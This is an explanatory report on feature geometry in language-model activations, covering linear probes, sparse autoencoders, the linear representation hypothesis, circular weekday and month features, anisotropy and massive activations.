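# Feature geometry beyond linear directions in neural representations

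## Activations, features and the idea that concepts are directions

Feature geometry is the study of the shapes that concepts take inside neural networks. A neural network turns every input into long lists of numbers, and each list is a point in a space of many dimensions. Inputs that differ in one respect, such as the day of the week they mention, give points that form a pattern. Researchers have mostly expected the simplest pattern, a straight line. In this view, each concept has its own direction in the space, and the more strongly the concept applies, the further the point lies along that direction. Many concepts look like this. Others form circles, helices or curved sheets, and researchers disagree about how common these shapes are, where they come from and whether they affect what a network does.

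### Layers and the residual stream

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers), combines the numbers using weights set during training, applies a simple non-linear function and passes on the result. The vector at a given layer is the network's activation there. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has a separate activation for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. Each activation has 768 numbers in GPT-2-small (2019) and 4,096 in Mistral 7B (2023).

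Transformer layers do not replace this vector. They add to it, and the running total at each token position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write the work of one layer as two additions (leaving out a rescaling step):

h′ = h + attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention carries information from one token position to another, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. No single coordinate of the stream is special, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get the same outputs. Researchers therefore have little reason to look for a concept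 on one coordinate, and they look for directions instead.

In this report, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a text is a question, whether it is about dogs, or which weekday it mentions. Some features can be described with one number, while others need several.

### Four tools

A linear probe tests whether one can read a property off the activation x by a weighted sum:

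prediction = w · x + b

The dot product w · x multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results; training on labelled examples sets w and b. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Bürger and colleagues ran true and false statements through Llama-3-8B and trained such a classifier on its activations. With some preprocessing, the classifier correctly distinguished true from false in 94% of test statements at layer 12. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a probe's accuracy depends on its own capacity as well as on the information in the activation. This is one argument for keeping probes linear, since a weighted sum can compute little by itself. However, a linear probe can miss information encoded nonlinearly.

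Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the direction v along which the values v · x vary most across a set of activations, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to v, and so on. The activations can then be plotted along two or three of these directions and inspected visually. A shape that accounts for little of the variation may not be visible in the first few directions.

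An intervention changes an activation in the middle of a run, and the experimenter watches the output. Steering adds a multiple of some vector v:

x_new = x + αv

Patching replaces activation values in one run with values from a run on a different input. An experimenter can replace only the part of an activation x that lies in a chosen subspace by using a projection P onto that subspace: x_new = x − Px + Px_other, where x_other is the activation from the other run. If the output changes as predicted, the later layers respond to whatever the experimenter changed.

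A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that takes activations apart into a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. It computes a code z and a reconstruction from it:

z = ReLU(Ex + b),  x ≈ Dz

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The columns of D are the dictionary vectors, and there are far more of them than x has coordinates. Each entry of z is a latent, which gives the strength of one dictionary vector. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the number of non-zero latents (in practice, a smoother substitute for that number). The method assumes that activations have the structure described by the linear representation hypothesis.

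### The linear representation hypothesis

The hypothesis joins two claims. Each feature is a single direction, and an activation is a sparse sum of such directions:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here aᵢ is the vector for feature i and zᵢ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any one input. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) kept the sum but proposed that some of its terms are small subspaces of two or more dimensions rather than single directions.

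The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" goes back to a 1976 psychology paper about a mental number line. Its present meaning spread after Elhage and colleagues took it up in 2022, and Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used it in 2023 and 447 in 2025. The phrase is still imprecise. In its strong form the hypothesis covers all features, so one good counterexample refutes it, but in its weak form it covers only some, and hardly anything could count against it. Lee and colleagues recommend that researchers specify the model, layer, feature and data each time, because the result can depend on how the feature is described. For example, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello represented the board linearly in terms of "mine" and "yours" rather than "black" and "white". Linear probes for "mine" and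 "yours" reached 99% accuracy at one of the middle layers, while probes for "black" and "white" reached only 62–75%.

The idea appealed partly because networks are largely built from weighted sums. If a feature is a direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out in a single step, and so can a researcher with a probe. Steering is equally simple, because adding the feature's vector should strengthen the concept in the output. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic increased the activation of one SAE latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's text drifted towards the Golden Gate Bridge. Lee and colleagues review work from 2025 in which probes and steering vectors also worked for refusal, sycophancy and hallucination, best around the middle of the network. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) calls such successes largely descriptive and looks for an explanation in the architecture.

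Treating concepts as directions is also attractive because it allows for superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, and a language model surely needs more concepts than that. But the space has room for vastly more directions that are *nearly* at right angles, and their overlaps cause little trouble if few features are active at once. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, because the neurons it predicts, which respond to several unrelated concepts, can also arise without it.

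Superposition also makes failed probes hard to interpret, because a linear probe can score poorly on a feature that is present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two independent features, each 0 or 1, share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. A readout with a ReLU recovers both features correctly unless both are on, which becomes very rare as the features become rare. The best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

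### Storing a feature and reading it back

Take a space of three dimensions and two concepts, "cat" and "happy". Let cat have the direction (1, 0, 0) and happy the direction (0, 1, 0). A text with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 3 has the activation

2 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0, 1, 0) = (2, 3, 0)

The activation's dot product with the cat direction is 2, and its dot product with the happy direction is 3. Most people picture the hypothesis this way, with the same vectors used for storage and readout.

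If cat is instead stored along (1, 0, 10) and happy along (0, 1, 10), the two vectors are only about 8 degrees apart. The same text then has the activation (2, 3, 50), and the old readout vectors, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), still return exactly 2 and 3. But each readout vector is about 84 degrees away from the vector that stores its concept. Measuring the amount of "cat" along cat's storage direction would give about 5 instead of 2, because most of happy lies along that direction too.

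This is more than a trick with small numbers. In February 2026 Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis into linear representation (the activation is a weighted sum of storage vectors aᵢ) and linear accessibility (a dot product with some readout vector bᵢ recovers each zᵢ). Reading feature i from a sum gives

bᵢ · x = zᵢ(bᵢ · aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ) over all other features j

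For a good readout, bᵢ · aᵢ must be close to 1 and the remaining terms must be close to 0. This does not require different storage vectors to be orthogonal, or aᵢ to point the same way as bᵢ. Garg and colleagues build a large family of features that can be read out accurately even though every storage vector contains one large shared component and every readout vector contains another. The storage directions are therefore almost parallel to each other, as are the readout directions, and each feature's storage direction is almost orthogonal to its readout direction.

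The construction needs long vectors, as in the example above. Garg and colleagues prove that if all vectors have length close to 1, storage and readout directions coincide and different features are nearly orthogonal, as in the familiar picture. Their proof shows what is possible but not what trained models do. Still, it removes one puzzle about SAEs, whose encoder and decoder often hold different vectors for the same latent, because neither vector has to be the "true" direction.

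In the same paper, Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions d are necessary to store m features when at most k are active at once. One method that works is to draw vectors at random and use them for both storage and readout. With on the order of k² log m dimensions, every pair has a dot product below ε/k, so k active features with strengths between −1 and 1 cannot together cause an error above ε. The paper proves that no other choice of vectors does much better, and that adding a bias and a ReLU to the probes does not help much either. Because d depends only on the logarithm of m, the number of features in superposition can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Linear readout still needs more dimensions than non-linear decoding, for which on the order of k log(m/k) suffice. Doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the dimensions needed for linear readout and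 roughly doubles those needed for non-linear decoding.

The required number of dimensions grows quadratically because the guarantee covers every possible combination of active features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that on the order of k log m dimensions are enough for a high probability of success when the combination is fixed and the feature directions are drawn at random. This weaker guarantee seems closer to what a network needs in ordinary use, though the directions in a trained network are not random. Both results assume linear storage, so neither is evidence for it.

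### Seven weekdays on a circle

In the cat example, a number measures how much of the concept is present. The weekday concept instead takes a value, such as Monday or Thursday, and a text about Thursday does not contain more of the concept than a text about Monday. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell and Rubin-Delanchy, 2025) describes this as the step from features that are present or absent to features that carry a value, possibly a continuous one.

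Suppose a network places the days at equal distances around a circle in a plane, with Monday at angle zero:

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

No single direction puts the days of the week in order, whichever day one starts from. Along the first axis, Tuesday ties with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday, and Thursday with Friday. Other directions break these ties but do no better at ordering the week. The arrows from each day to the next, including Sunday to Monday, point in seven directions spaced about 51 degrees apart. To order the days, a direction would need six of these arrows to point forward along it. Those six would have to fit within 180 degrees, but at most four can.

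Two directions together give the angle, which identifies the day. The circle has an intrinsic dimension of one (a single number locates a point on it) and an ambient dimension of two (it needs a plane to lie in). Engels and colleagues therefore call such a feature linear in the sense that it lies in a small flat subspace, and non-linear in the sense that this subspace is not a line. They also give a formal test of whether a feature needs its several dimensions.

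Linear probes would not reveal the circle. The direction that points at Wednesday gives a reading of 1 for Wednesday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a threshold of 0.8 detects Wednesday without error. The same holds for the other six days. Seven perfect probes would be consistent with seven separate one-dimensional features, but that description omits that Thursday lies next to Wednesday and that moving to the next day is the same rotation from any starting day.

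Engels and colleagues found circles of this kind for weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B; one of the weekday circles lay on the second and third principal components. *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports more shapes in newer models, including a curved manifold of colours and circles that a module in Llama 3.1 8B uses to add numbers. Even a clean circle does not rule out single directions, however, because *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that an ordered circle of months can emerge when a network compresses features that are each one-dimensional.

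### Three questions to keep apart

Probes and PCA are used to check whether the shape is present in a trained model's activations, and similar measurements are used on recordings from brains. These methods describe where the points lie for the inputs that researchers chose. Dictionary learning, which includes SAEs, can search without labels, but it looks for directions, so it may return a curve as several separate directions.

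To explain why a shape appears in a model's activations, theorists try to derive it from the statistics of the training data, such as which words occur together. Experimenters train small networks on data whose structure they know and check whether the predicted shape appears. They know the right answer in advance, which is never the case for a large language model, so success in a small network doesn't show that the explanation also holds for a large one.

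Evidence that a model uses a circular representation of the days of the week has to come from interventions, not from a plot or a probe. For example, researchers can move the activation along the circle from Wednesday to Thursday and check whether the answer shifts by a day. Lee and colleagues distinguish the use of a representation from its formation. Shi and colleagues distinguish six grades of claim, from "some decoder can extract this" to an account that correctly predicts the results of new interventions. A circle could pass the early grades, and have a well-understood origin in the data, even if no later layer uses it.

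## What makes a feature more than one direction

Suppose a model stores a place's latitude along one direction and its longitude along another. The activations for different places then spread over a flat plane, and two dot products give the latitude and longitude. The weekday circle also lies in a plane, but the days occupy only a curve around an empty middle. Two dot products still give a day's coordinates in that plane, though computing the angle from them takes a non-linear step.

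For some codes, no weighted sum of the coordinates recovers the encoded property. Suppose four activations lie at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the property is whether the two coordinates have the same sign. The activation fully determines the property, but every linear probe misclassifies at least one corner, because no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. Csordás and colleagues reported in 2024 that small recurrent networks store sequences in a non-linear code.

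### The argument over the word "linear"

Engels and colleagues first published their work on the weekday and month circles under the title *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. Chris Olah responded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that his own team had caused some of the confusion, because its 2022 definition of a linear representation combined the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He proposed using "linear" only for the mathematical behaviour. A representation is then linear if it has two properties, which he called composition as addition (features that are present together add their vectors) and intensity as scaling (a stronger feature gives a longer vector in the same direction).

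A circle can have both properties. Scaling any of its points moves that point along a ray from the origin, and the whole circle shrinks to the origin as the feature weakens. Since length represents intensity, a change in meaning has to be a change in angle. Engels and colleagues found something close to this in GPT-2, where the first principal component of the weekday activations tracks intensity and the next two contain the circle, so the full shape is more like a cone.

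Olah considered the claim that features add and scale deeper than the claim that they are one-dimensional, because much more depends on it. If some features have several dimensions, most interpretability work can continue with little change. For example, a probe for Thursday still follows a single direction, one ray of the cone. If features don't combine by addition, researchers no longer know how to think about a network's weights. Engels and colleagues agreed and changed their paper's title to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. The revised text disputes only the claim that every feature is one-dimensional.

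This left open when a circle should count as one feature rather than several one-dimensional features that tend to occur together. Olah suggested looking for continuity. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that favours a single feature. Engels and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Mistral 7B, with positive results, but their formal definition rests on statistics.

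### When a feature cannot be split

Engels and colleagues define a feature of dimension n as a function f that assigns a point in n-dimensional space to each input on which the feature is active. Over many texts, these points form a cloud, denser where inputs are more common. The feature is reducible if one can rotate and shift the cloud, then divide its coordinates into two groups a and b, so that at least one of these conditions holds:

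- The cloud is separable, meaning that a and b are statistically independent: p(a, b) = p(a) p(b).
- The cloud is a mixture of two parts that do not overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions because b is zero throughout it.

Latitude and longitude would be separable if they were independent across the places that texts mention. A dog-breed feature that gave every breed its own axis would be a mixture, because a text about a poodle would activate only the poodle axis. A feature is irreducible if no combination of rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture.

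Four equally frequent points spaced evenly around a circle reduce to two independent yes-or-no features. If the points are at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the two coordinates depend on each other, because one is zero whenever the other is not. Rotating the points by 45 degrees moves them to (±0.71, ±0.71), where all four combinations of signs are equally common, so the new coordinates are independent. A model that spaced the four seasons evenly around a circle would therefore have a reducible feature.

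a and b cannot be independent for the seven days or the twelve months, because each set of points lies on a circle. Independence requires a complete grid, in which every value of a occurs with every value of b. All points in one row lie on a straight line, which meets a circle at most twice. So the grid can have at most two columns and, by the same argument, two rows, which makes four points.

The mixture condition is less clear-cut. A line can pass through at most two of the seven days, so a one-dimensional part could account for no more than 2/7 of the cloud. Taken literally, the definition still counts this as a mixture, because a line can be drawn through any two points and the definition sets no minimum size for the parts. Real activations are also noisy and seldom meet either condition exactly. Engels and colleagues therefore use two indices to measure how reducible a feature is.

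The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all ways of splitting the feature:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

Mutual information measures how many bits a provides about b, so a low index means the feature nearly splits into independent parts. The index is 0 for the square. For seven exact, equally frequent points, the minimum is about 1.95 bits.

The ε-mixture index is the largest share of the cloud that fits into a thin band:

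M_ε(f) = max over v and c of P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] )

In a plane, v and c define a line, and the inequality holds for points much closer to that line than points in the cloud typically are. A high index means that much of the feature varies little along some direction. With ε = 0.1, the index is 0.5 for the four points and 2/7 (about 0.29) for the seven days. Points between the days would lower it further.

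Both indices depend on which texts one samples and how often each value occurs in them, not on what the network does with the feature. The four seasons count as reducible and the twelve months do not, though a network might handle both circles the same way. Engels and colleagues also considered a definition based on interventions, in which a subspace qualifies if replacing its contents has the same effect on the output as replacing the whole activation. They set it aside because it requires choosing a set of prompts, and they wanted to search without knowing in advance what to look for.

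### Superposition with subspaces

With irreducible features as the units, Engels and colleagues restate superposition. Their multidimensional superposition hypothesis describes an activation as

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + … + Vₘfₘ

Each fᵢ is an irreducible feature with a few coordinates, or zero when inactive. Each matrix Vᵢ maps those coordinates into a small subspace of the activation space. Any two of these subspaces are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of a unit vector in one and a unit vector in the other is at most a small δ. The ordinary hypothesis is the case where every fᵢ is a single number.

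The features must also be independent of one another wherever they are active together. This is a demanding condition, since texts about Christmas, for example, mention December more often than other texts do.

A network may be able to store fewer features if each one occupies a subspace with more dimensions. Engels and colleagues prove that the number of nearly orthogonal subspaces that fit in a d-dimensional space still grows exponentially with d. However, the exponent in their lower bound is inversely proportional to the square of the subspace's dimension, so it is a quarter as large for planes as for lines. Their upper bound is far higher, and the true maximum could lie anywhere between the two. If it is close to the lower bound, there is strong pressure on networks to represent each feature in as few dimensions as possible.

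### Searching for irreducible features

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoder dictionaries to find such features without labels. Two dictionary vectors are enough to span the plane of a circle, but both latents would then have to be active for nearly every point on it. The sparsity penalty favours a larger set of vectors spread around the circle, with only a few latents active at a time. Neighbouring vectors are similar, so a circle should appear as a cluster in the dictionary.

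The search first groups dictionary vectors by cosine similarity. For each group, it rebuilds the activations using only the latents in that group and leaves out tokens on which none of them is active. It then projects the rebuilt activations onto planes spanned by consecutive principal components (1 and 2, 2 and 3, and so on) and averages the two indices over these planes. On artificial data with two circles in perpendicular planes, the method recovered both circles almost exactly.

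About 25,000 latents from layer 7 of GPT-2-small were sorted into 1,000 clusters, and roughly half of these were inspected by eye. The inspection found three circles: days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century. All 1,000 clusters were then ranked by the separability index times (1 − mixture index), and the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th.

These ranks show that the indices agree with human judgement on three examples that people had already chosen. They are weaker evidence about the other clusters near the top, eight of which scored higher than the days of the week. The ranking also depends on how one combines the two indices. When Engels and colleagues instead used each cluster's position in two separate rankings, the days came 8th and the years 12th, but the months fell to 105th.

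Mistral 7B had fewer clearly irreducible features. Its dictionary had 65,536 vectors, too many for the same clustering method, so each vector was linked to its two nearest neighbours and links with a cosine similarity below 0.5 were cut. This produced 2,700 clusters. About 2,000 were inspected, and only the days and months, found again, were clearly irreducible. The Mistral circles also contained intermediate values, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

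Engels and colleagues say they do not know why they found so few multidimensional features. They may have failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters. Most such features might need more than two dimensions, so a search through planes could miss them. The clustering might also be too weak, or few such features may exist.

### Sums of points on manifolds

Later work makes the last explanation less likely. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) chose concepts that vary continuously, wrote sentences in which little else changed, and applied PCA to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They found smooth shapes for days, ages, temperatures and colours. They also found that similarity between dictionary vectors is not always enough to find a manifold, which suggests that the clustering is a weakness. Their plots do not show how common such shapes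 are, because they looked only at concepts they expected to have one.

Bhalla and colleagues generalise the sum again, to what they call an additive mixture of manifolds:

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + … , with only a few terms present at once

Here mᵢ is a point on manifold i, and fᵢ places that point in the activation space. For a text about a cold Thursday, the activation would be the sum of a point on the weekday circle and a point on a temperature curve. Each manifold has its own intrinsic dimension and lies in a flat subspace of somewhat higher dimension. If every manifold is a ray, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. If the dimensions of the subspaces add up to more than the dimension of the activation space, the manifolds are in superposition.

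Unlike the formula of Engels and colleagues, this one gives each term a smooth shape and does not require the terms to be independent. It also doesn't specify how often each value occurs, so a circle of seasons would be as good a manifold as a circle of months. Bhalla and colleagues prove results under this formula but do not claim that real networks satisfy it. They describe the word "manifold" as partly a convention and partly a hope.

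### Circles from one-dimensional features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defended the older picture in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume the linear representation hypothesis, under which activations are sums of feature directions, require the features' strengths to be nonnegative, and call these features atomic. One of their theorems supports the name. Suppose that at most K features are active at once, that every combination of K features occurs on some input, and that the strengths vary freely enough within each combination. Then no other dictionary of the same size describes the activations exactly with K or fewer active features, and any smaller dictionary that describes them exactly must sometimes use at least 2K.

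On this account, a circle of dates does not need a two-dimensional feature, because activation strengths alone can produce it. For example, each day of the week could have its own direction, at right angles to the other six. If a text about Wednesday activates only the Wednesday feature, and the other days work the same way, all seven days are equally far apart and do not form a circle. But if the text activates Wednesday at strength 1 and Tuesday and Thursday at 0.5 each, and the other days follow the same pattern, the squared distance is 1 between neighbouring days, 2.5 between days two apart, and 3 between days three apart. PCA then places the days on a perfect circle in its first two components, which hold 81% of the variance.

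Peng and colleagues looked for this effect in Gemini Embedding 2, a model that turns each text into a single vector. They gave it the 366 dates from "January 1" to "December 31" and selected twelve month-related latents from an SAE with 131,072 latents. They then applied PCA to the strengths of those twelve latents, without the dictionary vectors, and the dates still formed a manifold. Eight colour latents also gave a manifold for 374 strongly coloured hex codes. These shapes cannot come from dictionary vectors that point in similar directions, because the analysis used only the strengths. However, the latents were chosen by inspection, and a dictionary that covers a true circle with many local latents would give much the same result. The experiment shows that atomic features are compatible with manifolds, but it does not rule out this alternative.

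### What would separate the two accounts

The number of dimensions that a concept occupies can help test whether it has one atom per value, such as one for each day of the week. Peng and colleagues require any 2K atomic directions to be linearly independent, since otherwise the activation would not determine the strengths. Three vectors in a plane are always linearly dependent, so seven weekday atoms cannot share a plane. In the example above, the other 19% of the variance lies outside it. If some model's weekday activations stayed in a plane, or in the three dimensions of a cone, apart from noise, that would refute the idea of one atom per day. Finding extra dimensions would be less informative, because Olah had already warned that a model may bend a manifold into further dimensions to keep nearby values distinguishable. What looks like noise outside the first few components may therefore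 be part of the shape.

A better test is to enlarge the SAE's dictionary and measure the cosine similarity between neighbouring vectors. If the concept is a circle in a plane, a larger dictionary can place more vectors around it, and the similarity rises from 0.62 with seven evenly spaced vectors to 0.87 with twelve and 0.97 with twenty-four. If the concept consists of atoms, similar vectors are a sign that the dictionary is too small or allows too few active latents, and has merged atoms that often occur together. The similarity should then fall towards zero as the SAE grows.

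Peng and colleagues observed such a fall, but for a concept that has no obvious curve. Among latents for words that begin with "a", "ab", "ap" and similar prefixes, the median similarity was 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in one with 131,072. The larger SAE could also use twice as many latents at once, so size may not be the only cause. Repeating the measurement on temperature or hue would give direct evidence on the dispute. Weekdays are less suitable because most weekday texts sit at one of seven points, and an SAE would be expected to put a vector at each of them under either account.

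Stability across dictionaries, as Peng and colleagues measured it, is weak evidence for atoms. About 70% of the vectors in their SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger one they trained. Close matches would favour atoms, because a smooth circle has no preferred positions for dictionary vectors. But they count two vectors as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. If eight vectors are spaced evenly around a circle, every point on it is within 23 degrees of one of them, so vectors at arbitrary positions would also match. A stricter threshold, applied only to the latents of one continuous concept, would give a better test.

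The two sides have also studied different models. Engels et al. and Bhalla et al. examined activations inside language models that predict text, while Peng et al. tested their theory on the outputs of two embedding models and name the residual stream as a next step.

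## The overall shape of activations: anisotropy, outliers and intrinsic dimension

Searches for circles start from a concept, such as the weekdays, or from a dictionary of directions. Researchers can also study the whole cloud of activations that ordinary text produces, without choosing a concept. They measure how evenly the cloud spreads in all directions and how many coordinates are needed to describe it near any one point. These properties matter for curved features because a few very large values in an activation can keep PCA from revealing a small circle and can distort similarity measures.

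### Anisotropy and outlier dimensions

The cosine similarity of two activations is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If activations pointed in all directions equally often, the average cosine similarity of random pairs would be close to 0. Activations are anisotropic when this average is well above 0.

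*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine similarity between random words in GPT-2, in BERT (a transformer trained to fill in missing words) and in ELMo, an older recurrent model. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and rose to almost 1 in the last layer, where even unrelated words had nearly the same direction. Ethayarajh concluded that activations occupy a narrow cone, and subtracted the average for random pairs before interpreting any similarity. For example, in a layer where random words average 0.99, two uses of one word with a cosine of 0.95 are unusually different.

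A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, uᵢvᵢ / (|u||v|), so one can check which coordinates make it large. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, did this for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, in four transformers with 768 coordinates each. In the most anisotropic layer of each model, a single coordinate supplied most of the average:

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest coordinate |
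|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% |

In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. That coordinate contributes about 32,400 to the squared length of a typical activation, and the other 767 together contribute about 460. Even if two tokens' activations have nothing else in common, their cosine similarity is about 32,400 / 32,860, or 0.99, compared with about 0.01 when the large coordinate is removed.

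Centring, which subtracts the average activation from every activation, also brings the average cosine down to about 0, but it solves the problem only if the large coordinate is constant. Suppose this coordinate varies independently of the others, with a standard deviation of 18, a tenth of its mean. After centring, two tokens that are both one standard deviation above the mean in this coordinate have a cosine of about 0.42, whatever the tokens mean. If one is a standard deviation above and the other a standard deviation below, the cosine is about −0.42. PCA already centres the data, but its first component still lies along this coordinate and holds 42% of the variance, while a typical other direction holds less than 0.1%. A weekday circle among the other coordinates could appear only in later components. Removing the large coordinate solves both problems, as does standardising, which divides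 each centred coordinate by its standard deviation.

In real models, outlier coordinates vary between tokens. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the largest one from XLNet's last layer, the new cosine similarities explained only 3% of the variance in the original ones, so different pairs of tokens counted as similar. After they standardised the coordinates, cosine similarity agreed better with human judgements of word similarity, and this agreement no longer appeared to decline in later layers.

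The models use these coordinates, though not in proportion to their size. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found two outlier coordinates in BERT-base, 308 and 381, and disabled both in every layer. The model's loss on masked words rose from 2.30 to 4.53, whereas disabling two random coordinates raised it only to 2.31. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed one coordinate in one layer at a time and found that those dominating cosine similarity did not dominate the model's predictions. These results are compatible, because a coordinate can account for 88% of the cosine similarity and a smaller but still important part of the computation.

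Kovaleva and colleagues found the outliers in the weights of layer normalisation, a step that rescales an activation and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor. These separate factors are one way individual coordinates can take on a special role, which could not happen in a network whose computation was unaffected by rotating the activation space.

Researchers disagree about whether anisotropy is inherent to transformers. Some attribute it to training on tokens with very uneven frequencies. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) tests this explanation on character-level language models and on image and audio transformers, and finds anisotropy there too. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, conclude that the architecture is responsible. Their evidence counts against token frequency as the only cause,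 but anisotropy may still depend on details of design or training, even if many transformers share it.

It is also unclear whether anisotropy is harmful. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) cites work by Cai and colleagues in which activations looked isotropic locally, and questions the value of methods that force all the activations to spread out. *Meaning at the Planck scale?* (2024) describes mixed results from attempts to reduce anisotropy. A high average cosine similarity between activations is therefore weak evidence that a model wastes most of its activation space.

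### Massive activations

Many large language models have more extreme outliers at a few tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) use "activation" for a single number in the vector, and call one massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. A short sentence produces roughly 40,000 activations at one layer, and at most four are massive. They always lie in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and the first full stop or line break. LLaMA2-13B has them only at the first token, while Mixtral-8x7B also has them at words such as "and" and "of".

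In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear suddenly in layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30. They differ from outlier dimensions, which are large at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues counted 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none contained massive activations.

When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four massive values in LLaMA2-7B to zero at layer 2, the model could no longer predict text, and its average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing four ordinary values did no damage, and neither did replacing the massive values with their averages over 100 texts. The model therefore depends on the massive values, but they carry almost no information about the particular text and work like a constant that the model adds to its computation.

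This constant affects attention in the layers after it appears, where most attention goes to the tokens that carry it, even though they contribute little meaning. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, and a sink absorbs weight that would not be useful on other tokens.

One such token is enough to spoil a PCA plot. For example, if 1,000 activations have 4,096 coordinates and each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.3, setting one coordinate of one activation to 2,600 puts about 95% of the total variance in that coordinate. The first principal component then only separates that token from the other 999. The simplest remedy is to leave that token out of the PCA.

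The same effect can make a layer's activations seem compressed into few dimensions because of a single token. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that massive activations lower the entropy of a layer's activations, a measure of how evenly they spread over directions. In models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters, the entropy drop and the attention sinks both appeared when the first token's activation became extremely long in the middle layers.

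### Where massive activations come from

Researchers in 2026 traced massive activations to one or two MLPs, usually early in the network. In many recent models, an MLP computes two sets of weighted sums of its input, passes one set through a smooth gate and multiplies the two. Its output can therefore grow with the square of its input. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that in Llama 2 7B all the affected coordinates respond to nearly the same input direction s:

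output_k ≈ λ_k (s · h)²

Here h is the normalised activation, and λ_k is very large for only a few coordinates k. Because the first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, attention applies the same linear map to it in every text, and this map reliably turns it towards s. In each of seven models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced a massive activation when placed first. The residual stream carries the large values forward until a few late layers cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign.

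*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found a single layer of origin in Qwen3-4B, but attributed the effect partly to the normalisation step before the MLP. After that layer, the first token's activation pointed in nearly the same direction for every input tested.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute the formula above, which assumes that the gate leaves its input nearly unchanged. They found this approximately true in only one of six models. They attribute the massive outputs to a single coordinate of the MLP's input. In LLaMA-3.2-1B this is coordinate 894, which reached 8.8 at the first token of one example while every other coordinate stayed below 2 in magnitude. When they fed the MLP random vectors, massive outputs appeared if the largest value was at coordinate 894, but not if it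 was at coordinate 0 or 1742. In their derivation the output still grows with the square of the input, so the disagreement is about how the gate behaves and what triggers the massive outputs.

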